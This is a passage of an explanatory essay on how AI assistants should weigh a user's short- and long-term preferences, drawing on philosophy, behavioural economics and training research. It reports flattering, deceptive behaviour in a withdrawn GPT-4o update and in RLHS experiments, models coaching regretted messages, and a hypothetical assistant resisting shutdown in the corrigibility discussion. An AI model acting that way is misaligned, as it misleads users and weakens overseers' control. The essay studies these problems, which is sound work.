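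Armstrong's example also counts against the long-run criterion. Applied strictly, the criterion would favor a healthy centenarian's old wish to die at a hundred over their present wish to live another year, which few people would accept. If the user's long-run preference should prevail in the course example, it can't be merely because she had it first or because it concerns the longer term.

The philosopher J. D. Trout suggests a better reason in *A Restriction Maybe, But Is It Paternalism?* (2007). He argues that important values should come before less important ones, and that long-term goals have no priority as such. Correcting people's biases tends to favour the long term only because people seldom save too much. He adds that people often mispredict which specific things will matter to them later. They expect a sports car or a holiday home to make them lastingly happier, then get used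 to it.

A person can safely plan for more money in retirement, but not choose the exact house decades ahead. Similarly, the assistant can trust the traveller's lasting wish for a secure income more than her wish, a year in advance, to take this particular course. Under Trout's test, the travel could also come first if, for example, she has a seriously ill grandmother abroad, because she can postpone the course but not the visit.

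### What people endorse about their own phone use

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports a 2020 field experiment that offers some evidence on how often people side with their earlier decisions once they have had to live with them. The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements and had them install an Android app that recorded their screen time. The study focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

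A randomly chosen group could also set a daily time limit for each app on their phone. A new limit didn't take effect until the next day, and users usually couldn't override it on the spot. People therefore chose their limits a day before they were tempted to exceed them, much as the traveller chooses the course a year before she has to give up any travel.

The researchers offered no reward for setting limits, but 78% of the group set limits that constrained them and kept using them into the final weeks. The group's use of the six kinds of app fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks compared with the control group. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for three weeks of access to the tool. This is better evidence that people endorsed the limits than a single answer in advance, because they had felt the limits interrupt them for weeks and could have removed them with a day's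 delay.

Separately, the researchers paid a random group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that. Using an app today therefore makes people want it more later. An assistant that serves a user's wish today may likewise strengthen that wish tomorrow, in which case later requests are not independent evidence of what the user wants.

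Allcott and colleagues fit a model to both results and estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of the use they studied, or 48 minutes a day. The figure depends on assumptions about how demand responds and how habits fade. It also takes the earlier choice as its standard, because they define a self-control problem as using more than one would have chosen in advance. The estimate therefore measures how far people's choices conflict rather than how much harm they suffer.

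Participants reported only small benefits. In *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put the gain in overall well-being at 0.09 standard deviations for the paid group and 0.04 for the group with limits, the second too small to distinguish from zero. They stress that people can use a product more than they would like and still benefit a lot from it.

### Why engagement misleads

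Most software doesn't ask its users to decide in advance, but infers what they want from what they do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how this can go wrong even when the platform's only goal is to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest may be hoping the host will take the bowl away.

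In their model, a user views items such as videos one at a time. Her forward-looking self gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and each item costs her W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. After each item, it wants to continue with probability q. Her impulsive self is drawn on to the next item with probability p, whether or not the forward-looking self has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content. The expected length of a session and its expected value to the forward-looking self are

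Length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

Value = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items she wants and the second covers those she views after she has had enough. If the value would be negative, she stays away. The table uses v = 3 and W = 1.

| q | p | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1/2 | 4/5 | 6 | 0 |
| 5/6 | 0 | 6 | 12 |

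The platform observes only the number of items. As p rises from 0 to 4/5, sessions become three times as long while their value to the user falls to zero. If p rose any further, she would quit just after her longest sessions. In the last row, she also views six items per session, but they are worth 12 to her because she wants all of them.

Moreish content isn't always bad, since what grips a user's impulsive self may also please her reflective self. But Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it must be either more moreish, or less valuable per item but able to hold her interest for longer. A long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done is their example of the second kind. An assistant that took forty messages to plan a trip that needed four would have the same fault. Its user would look highly engaged, even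 though nothing had tempted her to continue.

An assistant that inferred the traveller's time horizon from her clicks could make a similar mistake. If she spent every evening looking at hotels and never opened the page about the course, the assistant would conclude that she cares only about this year. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest collecting other evidence, such as surveys of how satisfied people are with the time they spent, or data on whether they leave as soon as they get a break.

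Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly assume that the forward-looking self's preferences are the person's actual ones, so their model does not show that this self is right. Someone who agrees with Infante and colleagues would reject that assumption but could still accept that the same behaviour fits two very different accounts of what a user wants.

### Reading a reversal in one user

An assistant can learn little from averages about the person it is serving. In the phone experiment, about 42% of participants didn't want to change their phone use, while about 40% wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of phone use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. An assistant that assumed the average of 48 minutes would be badly wrong about both groups.

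The participants had also volunteered, and the surveys guided them through setting limits that matched their own ideal. Allcott and colleagues expect that the tool would have had a smaller effect otherwise. A user who wants help limiting her phone use has revealed nothing about how she weighs travel against income, and she may be impulsive about her phone but not about that choice.

If the traveller declines the course today, the reason could be present bias, steep exponential discounting or doubt about the extra income. The assistant can test for present bias by asking whether she would commit now to taking the course next January. She would say yes if the reason were present bias, and no if it were either of the others.

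A user who postpones a course to travel may have good reasons. If a friend can travel with her only this year, then travelling now and studying next year is a sensible plan, not a sign of bias. She may also have changed her mind after meeting people who took the course and regretted it. The assistant should therefore ask what has changed before treating her latest answer as a lapse. If nothing has, it has good evidence that her wishes conflict, but it still needs a standard of welfare to judge which one serves her better.

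## The horizon a user would endorse on reflection

One possible standard is the time horizon the user would endorse after careful thought. But she could think it through in several ways, and they might lead to different answers.

The traveller could take longer to decide. If she sleeps on her request for a year of travel, she may realise that she will need work in January, but she won't think of a course she has never heard of. She could also look at the price and the extra income with the assistant before deciding. She would then know more, but the assistant would have chosen what to show her. Or the assistant could predict what she would conclude and act on that. This takes none of her time, so the assistant could do it for hundreds of small choices, but she might never find out when it had guessed wrong.

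### Christiano's proposal

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed assistants that focus on the next step but judge it by what the user would think after long reflection. In *Act based agents*, he describes systems that serve their users' short-term instrumental preferences, meaning what people want done next as a step towards their goals. Someone choosing a chess move may want to castle, keep a bishop, win the game, earn respect for a research team and ultimately live a fulfilling life, and an act-based assistant serves the wants near the start of that list.

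Christiano expects such assistants to tolerate errors in their idea of what people want. Even one with a vague idea would know not to kill its user. One with a roughly correct idea would ask her what to do without manipulating her, and her answers would gradually correct the remaining errors. But these assistants have only as much foresight as the user, so Christiano proposes improving her judgement. She can consult other AI systems, take days over a decision that a machine makes in seconds, or hand it to people she trusts.

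In a later online discussion, he described the target as "short-term preferences-on-reflection", or what the user would want to happen in the near term if she had a long time to think about it. Similarly, a chess program such as AlphaZero may favour one move after a quick evaluation and another after a long search. Both methods evaluate the next move, but the search takes account of much more of what could follow. The traveller, likewise, has to decide what to do with $3,000 this week. Her immediate answer may be to book flights, but after long thought she might choose to enrol in the course.

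Christiano thinks reflection is essential because people want things from an assistant that they can't judge on the spot. A user wants to stay in control and be well informed, but she may be unable to tell whether she is. An assistant that only had to satisfy her current impression could do so by keeping her comfortably ignorant. He applies the same reasoning to resources whose usefulness she can't yet see, which affects how an assistant plans.

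### Six senses of "short"

The phrase confused several people in the discussion. One of them, Issa Rice, listed six ways a preference can be short or long. The table applies them to the traveller.

| What varies | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| How far ahead the preference reaches | what happens this month | what happens over thirty years |
| What the assistant evaluates | the next action, such as booking a flight | an open-ended goal, such as a good career |
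| How much the user has reflected | what she says now | what she would say after long deliberation |
| How far the assistant searches | the first few itineraries it finds | a search thorough enough to find the course |
| How the assistant's aim is defined | whatever she wants, under that description (*de dicto*) | the particular things she wants, such as a month in Lisbon (*de re*) |
| How she can check a plan | she understands the reasons unaided | she can evaluate the reasons with help from AI systems |

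Rice suspected that the *de dicto* distinction might duplicate one of the others. Rice also distinguished between cases where the user does the reflecting herself and cases where the assistant predicts what she would conclude.

How far ahead a request reaches is separate from how much thought goes into it. "Book me a flight to Lisbon for Friday" doesn't reach far ahead, but the assistant might search every fare and work out that the user would, on reflection, pay extra for a refundable ticket. "Make sure I never worry about money again" reaches decades ahead, but the user may have typed it in a temper after a bank charge. So the horizon a user would endorse on reflection can be short. Someone with a terminal illness could think for weeks and sensibly conclude that only this year matters.

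Christiano replied that by "short-term" he meant a preference about the near future and about the next action, and that "on reflection" referred only to how much the user had thought. How far the assistant searches is separate, because it measures how well the assistant finds plans. He considered thinking with AI help a reasonable way to approximate reflection, but he didn't define reflection that way.

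### The junk-food objection

Another participant objected that an assistant limited to the near future would serve people's cravings. Even on reflection, people like the taste of junk food, and they avoid it because of its later effects. An assistant that ignored those effects would conclude that they want it. Extending "short-term" to a hundred years would fix this case, but the assistant would then disregard its user's views about anything later.

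Christiano answered that the preferences are about near-term events, but that people rank those events partly by their later consequences. If the traveller would rather enrol this week than book flights because of her income over the next five years, her preference is about this week but already takes those years into account. This answers the objection, but it also means that "short-term" doesn't limit how far ahead the assistant must look, because it has to look as far as she would when ranking the options. The assistant still takes only a short step before she can judge again.

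The objection also depends on the assumption that people disapprove of their snacks on reflection. Vosgerau, Scopelliti and Huh (2019) point out that, in the main theories of self-control, eating for pleasure is a failure only if the eater thinks it violates her own more important long-term goals. Researchers often don't test whether she thinks so. Someone who enjoys cake and has no such goal isn't making a mistake by eating it, so an assistant shouldn't presume that she would want to diet on reflection.

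### When the present user disagrees

Christiano anticipated the worry that an assistant might satisfy the user-on-reflection while making the actual user unhappy. He thought we shouldn't expect this from an assistant that was well calibrated and understood people well enough to follow this debate. If it decided not to defer to the actual user, it should be right on average. Rice replied that the actual user and the user-on-reflection are likely to disagree about many things, because the point of reflection is to change people's minds. An assistant that follows the user-on-reflection will therefore often displease the actual user.

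Wei Dai, who shared Rice's confusion, raised the example of the off switch. Researchers originally called a system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. If an assistant concludes, rightly or wrongly, that its user would on reflection want it to keep running, and acts on that conclusion, it will resist when she tries to switch it off. Christiano answered that corrigibility differs from satisfying preferences-on-reflection. Most people would presumably want a corrigible assistant on reflection, but he allowed that developers may want to enforce corrigibility in every case as a safeguard, even where users would on reflection prefer something else.

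Dai also noted that such an assistant must learn how the user would want to reflect and start from an accurate picture of her, or even careful reasoning may lead it to a conclusion she wouldn't reach. Dai was unsure who was supposed to do the hypothetical judging, the user or an overseer estimating what the user wants.

Christiano conceded that even a perfect prediction could miss what someone actually prefers. For example, a person might become selfish while reflecting and end up opposed to what she values now. He still considered some idealised process of reflection the best method available, since anyone who found a better one could make it part of the process. That may be true, but an assistant can only estimate what the ideal process would conclude. Even if its estimates are right on average, it could still fail an individual user, for instance by enrolling a traveller in a course when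 she asked for flights.

### Whether reflection favours a long horizon

Many philosophers have thought that reason favours counting the whole of one's life. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, held that a rational person cares equally about all its parts. John Rawls also held this view, and *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future* quotes him as writing that "rationality implies an impartial concern for all parts of our life". This view is called *temporal neutrality*, and it holds that the mere fact that something comes later is no reason to care less about it. Parfit (1984) calls the opposite attitude the bias towards the near, and notes that it extends well beyond the immediate future.

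A temporally neutral traveller could still allow for the chance that she will leave her occupation, or that money will matter less to her once she has more of it. On the facts given, she would count the full $6,000 and take the course.

Neutrality requires more than consistency. *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* describes someone who wants a cookie today rather than tomorrow but doesn't mind waiting an extra day once the wait is already a week. Neutralists object to the first preference even without the inconsistency. They would also object to a traveller who discounts at a steady 30% a year, even though she never reverses a plan.

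Meghan Sullivan's *Time Biases* (2018) defends neutrality with two arguments, which Timmerman's *Review of Time Biases* (2020) sets out premise by premise. The first starts from the principle that a rational agent wants her life from now on to go as well as possible. Someone who is biased towards the near will sometimes choose a smaller good now over a larger one later, even though her life would go better with the larger one, so her preference is irrational. Timmerman gives the example of the many people who would rather have a three-hour colonoscopy in eighteen months than a two-hour one today. The second argument is that rational preferences ignore arbitrary differences, and that distance from the present is one.

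A determined discounter can resist both arguments. She can say that she now wants a life with its good things early, so a later good that looks larger on a neutral scale isn't larger by her standard. She can also deny that distance in time is arbitrary, which is the point in dispute. According to Campbell's review of *Time Biases* (2019), Sullivan suggests that the bias feels natural because our ancestors controlled the near future much better than the distant future, so those with stronger feelings about what was close were more likely to survive. A user who accepted this might trust the feeling less when choosing a pension, because she can affect what happens in forty years.

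Neutrality also conflicts with a preference that most people have. In a case of Parfit's, a hospital patient who has lost her memory knows only that she either had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it tomorrow. Most people would hope for the ten hours, because they would be over. Greene and Sullivan argue in *Against Time Bias* (2015) that anyone who rejects the bias towards the near should reject this preference too. But someone who thinks hard about the case and would still hope for the ten hours has some reason to doubt that timing is irrelevant.

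Other philosophers defend *pure time preference*, which means preferring one thing to another merely because of when it comes. Rosemary Lowry and Martin Peterson argue that someone may rationally prefer the opera tonight to an equally good performance next month. Critics replied that equal value is a reason to be indifferent. Lowry and Peterson answer in *Pure Time Preference* (2016) that equal values cancel out and so give no reason for indifference. Their argument would let the traveller choose the earlier of two equally good trips. It doesn't show that she may give up $6,000 later for $3,000 now, since those values are unequal.

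*Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible than across generations* (2019), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, offers a defence that could cover valuing the same thing less when it comes later. It distinguishes how good someone feels from whether she gets what she wants. Putting off the dentist is a mistake if only pain counts, because the pain will be just as real when it comes. But a basketball fan may badly want the Knicks to win the title in 2022 and care much less about a win in 2030. That preference may be groundless, but it still counts for something if satisfying people's preferences matters in itself.

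*Pure and Impure Time Preferences* doubts that the dispute can guide anyone, because agents who make decisions aren't the kind who could have a pure time preference. The traveller's impatience is presumably mixed with doubts about the course, her age and who can travel with her. People who have reflected on these questions for years still disagree, so an assistant can't assume that a user who thought carefully would want a longer horizon. If Sullivan's arguments are sound, they establish what the user ought to conclude, but an assistant that imposed this conclusion as her reflective horizon would be relying on a theory of rationality instead of predicting what she would endorse.

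### Caring less about a distant self

Parfit also suggested a reason for discounting that doesn't depend on dates. A person usually shares more memories, beliefs, hopes and traits with the self she will be next month than with the self she will be in thirty years. If her concern follows this *psychological connectedness*, she will care less about the distant self, much as people care more about a close friend than about a stranger. The economists Rizzo and Whitman similarly argue in *Escaping Paternalism Book Club* that discounting the well-being of a distant future self may be no more irrational than discounting a stranger's.

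Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, finds this explanation of discounting more convincing than one based on the risk of dying before the reward arrives. For that risk to explain why someone prefers one block of chocolate today to two next week, she would have to think she had a 50% chance of dying within the week, assuming her enjoyment rises in proportion to the amount.

Sullivan rejects the appeal to connectedness. She imagines Jonathan, a stressed and extroverted lawyer who goes on a retreat and becomes quiet, attending only to his breath and movements. She thinks the coming change gives him no less reason, before the retreat, to care what happens to him during it. Campbell doubts the case settles anything. Jonathan may have had a quiet disposition all along, and would then still be closely connected to his later self. If the retreat really rewired him and removed all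 his current goals, caring less may not be so irrational.

The philosopher Arif Ahmed objects that connectedness fades unevenly. Most short-lived memories disappear within the hour, while character and important memories last for years. Discounting that follows connectedness will therefore be steep at first and then flatten, which leads people to reverse their plans. Suppose the traveller's concern for herself one to six years ahead is 0.60, 0.50, 0.45, 0.42, 0.40 and 0.39 of her concern for herself now. A year before the choice, the $3,000 of travel is worth $1,800 to her and the course's five years of income are worth $2,592, so she prefers the course. A year later, the travel is worth the full $3,000 and the income $2,844, so she prefers the travel.

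Present bias produces the same reversal. The assistant can't distinguish the two by asking her whether she would commit now to next year's course, since she would say yes in either case. It would have to ask how she thinks about her later self.

Ahmed considers this kind of discounting irrational because it can cost people money for nothing. Pettigrew gives the example of someone who pays for a ticket to *Hamilton* in the morning, then pays again in the afternoon to switch to *In the Heights*, which she could have had for free from the start. But he denies that this makes her irrational, because she may never receive such a pair of offers and no other set of preferences would serve her better in every situation she might face. An assistant that acts immediately on every instruction makes the costly sequence more likely, though, because a user who keeps changing her mind will pay a cancellation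 fee each time.

Connectedness probably makes little difference to most adults over the five years of the course, but it matters more when someone in her twenties asks for help planning her old age.

### When the choice changes the chooser

A future self may also want different things, and the user's choice can determine what those are. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience *personally transformative* if it changes someone's values, as becoming a parent often does. Even an assistant that gave every future year full weight would have to decide whose values to judge those years by. Pettigrew imagines a pension scheme that offers Erik a trip to a high-octane theme park at the age of ninety for an extra £50 this month. He would love the trip now but probably won't at ninety, so buying it would mean planning far ahead based on his present tastes.

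One option is to let the user's later self judge. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed a similar test for nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that steer people without removing any choices. A nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, concedes the criterion is somewhat ambiguous and distinguishes people who already have clear preferences, which a nudge can help them satisfy, from people with a self-control problem.

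*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) discusses an objection from Paul and Sunstein. In the example, a government nudges someone who prefers a child-free life into adopting. He bonds with the child and is glad of the nudge, but only because it changed his values.

Asking people both before and after a choice doesn't solve the problem. Pettigrew describes someone who values becoming a parent at 128 and staying child-free at 120. If he adopts a child, he will value being a parent at only 12 and being child-free at 8. He prefers parenthood at both times, but choosing it would leave him with a life he values at 12 instead of one he values at 120.

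Pettigrew's solution is to treat a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and to give each a weight:

Value of an outcome = w₁ × past self's value + w₂ × present self's value + w₃ × future self's value

The weights add up to 1, and each value is what that self would assign to the outcome if it happened. With three quarters of the weight on the present self and a quarter on the future self, becoming a parent scores 99 and staying child-free scores 120, so this weighting doesn't support a nudge toward parenthood.

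The traveller's choice could change her too. Suppose a full year abroad would make her value freedom more, while the course would lead to work she came to love. The figures below are invented and use one scale for all her selves.

| Self | Value of travel only | Value of the course |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's | 50 | 60 |
| Today's | 70 | 50 |
| Future, after travel only | 60 | 50 |
| Future, after the course | 40 | 80 |

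She would be glad of either choice afterwards, so asking her then would vindicate whatever the assistant had arranged. (Pettigrew also describes the reverse, a novelist whose standards will rise if she writes her book. She will regret writing it if she does, and regret not writing it if she doesn't.)

For each option, the weighted sum counts only the future self who would exist if the user chose it. With weights of 0.1 for last year's self, 0.6 for today's and 0.3 for the future one, travel scores 5 + 42 + 18 = 65 and the course scores 6 + 30 + 24 = 60. If the weight on today's self drops to 0.4 and the weight on the future self rises to 0.5, travel scores 63 and the course 66. If the weight on last year's self stays at 0.1, travel scores higher whenever the weight on today's self is above 0.475.

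The weights therefore largely replace the discount factor, and Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom in setting them. People should normally give every self some weight, unless they find its values morally abhorrent. A past self who made sacrifices may deserve more, which could apply here if last year's traveller saved the $12,000. A future self who bears most of the consequences may also deserve more. Beyond that, people may favour the selves they identify with. Pettigrew rejects a rule of equal weights because it could make decisions feel alien to the person making them. The traveller can therefore use the formula to see what her choice depends on, but her assistant can't use it to determine which weights are right.

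Paul raises a further difficulty, arguing that nobody can rationally choose an experience if they can't anticipate what it will feel like. In Campbell's account, Sullivan replies that someone choosing for another person needs to know whether the outcome will be worthwhile for that person, not how it will feel. An assistant choosing for the traveller can't imagine her life after the course, but it can find out how people like her felt about their lives after taking it.

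### Evidence and checking

Pettigrew lists four sources of evidence about the weight a person gives her different selves: what she says, what she has chosen, what other people say, and what they choose. For example, suppose most people give little weight to selves they don't identify with. If the traveller says she can't recognise herself in the person the course would make her, the assistant has reason to expect her to give that person little weight.

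A monthly pension payment that she has made for six years may reflect only inertia, but raising it after each pay rise suggests that she wants later years counted. A goal she brings up unprompted over several years is better evidence than one she agrees to when the assistant suggests it. Her regrets are useful too, particularly about choices she made with all the relevant facts. But her pension, like her phone use, may reveal little about how she would weigh a month in Lisbon. Rizzo and Whitman argue that people trade off particular satisfactions at different times and have no abstract rate of time preference.

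The user may also not have a preference for the assistant to find yet. Pettigrew thinks many people haven't set a rate for discounting the future because they have never considered it. Others may have thought about a choice but be unable to rank the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes Kay, who finds neither a six-day beach holiday with her children nor a two-month painting course better than the other. If the two were exactly equal, a slight improvement to either would make her prefer it, but it doesn't. An assistant could test for this by asking the traveller whether she would take the course if it cost $50 less. If neither that nor a $50 travel voucher would lead her to choose, the assistant should report that it has no prediction, since any answer it gave might create the preference it claimed to have found.

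When the assistant does have a prediction, it can check it with her by saying, "I think you would want the later income counted once you saw the figures. Is that right?" It should show her both plans, including what each would cost her this year, and ask again a few days later if the decision can wait. She may have thought about her answer for only ten minutes, but that is still closer to reflection than her original request.

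Over many decisions, she could also check Christiano's condition that the assistant be well calibrated. Before each question, the assistant would record how confident it was that she would agree. If it was 80% confident on 50 occasions, she should have agreed about 40 times. If she agreed only 30 times, it is overconfident about what she would endorse and should ask her more often.

A user who often agrees with the assistant's predictions about her preferences may just tend to go along with them. To test for this, the assistant could show her its prediction in a random half of cases and, in the rest, record it privately before asking which plan she prefers. If her choice matched the prediction 90% of the time when she saw it and 60% when she didn't, much of the apparent accuracy would come from the assistant's influence.

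## The horizon built into an assistant

When a user doesn't specify a time horizon and the assistant can't predict what she would endorse, the assistant plans over its own. Developers rarely choose that horizon directly. It comes from the text the model is trained on, how training scores its answers, and when people judge those answers.

### How training sets a horizon

A language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people. That text includes savings advice, stories of impulse purchases and much research on human impatience. Mazyaki and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which someone asks a model how it chose between 20 cents later and slightly less now. The model answers that it has no inherent sense of time and no use for money, and that it estimated where people typically switch from one option to the other. An assistant that worked this way would plan for a user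 as if she were as impatient as the average participant in an economics experiment.

Developers then train the model further with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the procedure. The model writes responses to a prompt, the training system rates them using several reward signals, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. An *episode* is the stretch of activity over which a program collects reward. In this training, it ends with the response or, if the assistant uses tools, often with the task.

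Events after the episode cannot directly affect the reward, whatever the discount factor, γ. Within the episode, γ applies to steps such as words or tool calls, so a γ of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, which may take less than a minute. A developer could set γ to 1 and still train a model only on its next reply.

Such a model can still give sensible advice about a pension, because the people who rate its answers think about the future. If they prefer a travel plan that mentions the course, the model learns to mention courses. Its horizon depends partly on how far ahead the raters think and how well they can predict the results of advice they have just read.

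### When people give feedback

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, partly because the company had relied too much on early feedback. The update, fully released on 25 April 2025, flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily.

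The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but automated evaluations looked good and a small trial group liked it, so OpenAI released it. The trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so it measured much the same quick approval that the training had rewarded.

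OpenAI called this an early assessment and named several possible causes, including changes to memory. Some people would still enjoy flattery a year later, so timing is only part of the issue.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the timing of feedback more directly. Someone who rates advice immediately has to predict how it will turn out, and the assistant can influence that prediction. Training on these ratings therefore rewards an assistant for making people too optimistic. *RLHS* instead shows raters the consequences before they rate the advice. Because real consequences take time and can hurt people, a language model simulates what the user does and what happens next.

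They define the user's utility, U, as a discounted sum of rewards over the N steps after the conversation ends, where N is large enough for her to experience the results. An immediate rating reflects the value of U she expects, given what the assistant has told her. A hindsight rating reflects the value the simulation produces. The simulation can run without access to the assistant's answer, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting the forecast, even if the simulation is inaccurate.

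In the main test, an assistant advised a shopper who needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and couldn't see which of three products had it. The shopper's utility was −1 for buying a product without the feature and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while utility fell below zero. One model trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

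Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use assistants trained by the two methods.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after deciding (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why OpenAI's trial could miss this kind of problem. People were about equally pleased with both assistants until they learned what they had bought.

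But a shopper finds out about the resolution as soon as she switches the television on, so the experiment tested honesty more than long-term planning. Training an assistant to advise on the course would require simulating five years of the traveller's life. The developer would still have to set the horizon by choosing N and γ. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer, multi-stage processes would require more adaptive simulations.

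Later feedback also helps only if people discover what went wrong. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Claude, describes about 50 cases in which people sent messages that the model had drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and frequently regretted them immediately. In another 50 or so, people adopted elaborate false beliefs, such as that intelligence agencies were watching them. Many acted on these beliefs, and most still held them when the conversation ended. If people had rated their conversations a few days later, they would probably have marked down the ones that led to the messages, but might have rated the ones about surveillance highly. Such cases were very rare, and the study could detect regret only when someone expressed it in the same conversation.

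### Training for long-run well-being

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers don't currently make long-run well-being a target of post-training, the stage that follows learning to predict text. A model can be safe and well behaved and still have learned mainly to please people in its next reply. They want providers to offer at least one opt-in mode trained and tested on later outcomes, such as regret and progress towards goals. They would keep ordinary preference training for tasks like coding and summarising, where people can judge success immediately.

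The main technical difficulty is *credit assignment*, or working out which of many earlier replies contributed to a later result. Suppose someone asks every few days whether a romantic interest's silence means anything. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply each time, but over several weeks it may keep the person from facing the situation. Rating each reply separately would not penalise this cumulative effect.

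Anderson and colleagues suggest three training signals. The one that would take the fewest resources scores each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty, though researchers would first have to show that these features improve people's lives. The second would take more resources and uses a model that predicts from the start of a conversation how it will turn out. This would give earlier replies some of the credit for the outcome, but developers would still have to decide which outcomes to aim for. The third would take the most resources. It compares whole conversations by their results, which developers would have to collect over time.

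They propose following up with volunteers days or weeks later. For the traveller, even a year would be too soon. By then she would have earned back only $1,200 of the course's price, so she would report a loss. A model trained on that report would learn to advise against the course. Her later income would also depend on her health, her employer and the economy, so one person's result would be weak evidence about the advice.

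Anderson and colleagues accept that long-term measurement is noisy and could invite surveillance, and they want any data collection to be minimal and voluntary. To limit paternalism, they would let users choose whether the assistant simply does what they ask, thinks with them or challenges them, and would let them overrule it. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people. Choosing a "well-being" mode doesn't specify whether the assistant should consider effects over one year or thirty. Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose what each mode optimises, and that disclosure would be more useful if it included a time period.

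### Measuring a model's patience

Researchers can't read an assistant's horizon from its training settings, so they infer it from its choices. A common instrument is the psychologist Kris Kirby's questionnaire, which offers 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger sum later. It uses a *hyperbolic* formula for the present value V of an amount A after a delay of D days:

V = A / (1 + kD)

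A higher k means steeper discounting. Value falls quickly at first and then more slowly, the pattern that leads people to reverse their plans. Each question has a k at which the two options are equally valuable. For $31 today or $85 in a week, that k is (85/31 − 1)/7, or about 0.25. Someone who takes the $31 has a higher k. The score is the k that best fits all 27 answers.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave the questionnaire to four models and compared their answers with published results for people. The last two columns below follow from the formula.

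| Respondent | k | Value now of $100 in 180 days | Delay that halves a sum's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and Qwen3-8B | 0.0016 | $78 | 625 days |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | $69 | 400 days |
| Human controls | 0.013 | $30 | 77 days |
| Heroin patients | 0.025 | $18 | 40 days |

For Claude and Gemini, the $100 is worth 100/(1 + 0.0016 × 180), or about $78. For the human controls, it is worth 100/(1 + 0.013 × 180), or about $30. If a landlord offered the traveller $50 today instead of a $100 deposit in 180 days, an assistant with the models' k would wait, while a typical person in the control group would take the $50.

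The models' discount rates are low only by comparison, however. At a k of 0.0016, $100 in a year is worth $63 today, so waiting the year would require about 58% interest. The five years of income from the course would be worth about $2,413, and an assistant that used this k would turn the course down.

The questionnaire's delays end at about six months, and its results don't extend well to longer ones. At Qwen3-4B's k, $20,000 in six months is worth about $13,700 and $100,000 in ten years is worth about $9,900, so the model would be expected to take the earlier payment. But in the investment test described earlier, it chose the later payment 99% of the time when the prompt gave no deadline.

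Rios-Sialer and colleagues also varied the later payment for the two Qwen models, up to 20 times the immediate sum, until the model changed its answer. Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 26 of the 27 questions. Its median k was 0.018, about seven times its questionnaire score and higher than that of the human controls. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it changed its answer on only 10 questions, mostly because it took the immediate money however large the later payment was, for example choosing $31 today over $620 in a week.

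Asked to answer as a heroin user, Qwen3-4B chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but switched to the later payment at $925. It gave nearly the same reasons both times, all of which favoured taking the money today. When the larger Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing in the same role, it chose the later payment on 22 of 27 questions, and its reasoning mentioned recovery and self-control. Real heroin patients are less willing to wait than other people. The model had probably learned from stories about recovery, which suggests that training text can produce a horizon that fits neither the user nor the people the text describes.

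This search covered only the two small Qwen models. Larger models may be more consistent, but the order of the options also affected some of their answers in the investment test.

### Finding and shifting the preference inside a model

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also looked for the preference inside Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. To find where this information is present, they trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to read the preference from the activity in each of the layers the model uses to process text. They also used *activation patching* to find which parts of the model affect its answer. This method runs the model on two prompts with different time horizons, copies part of the activity from one run into the other, and checks whether the choice changes.

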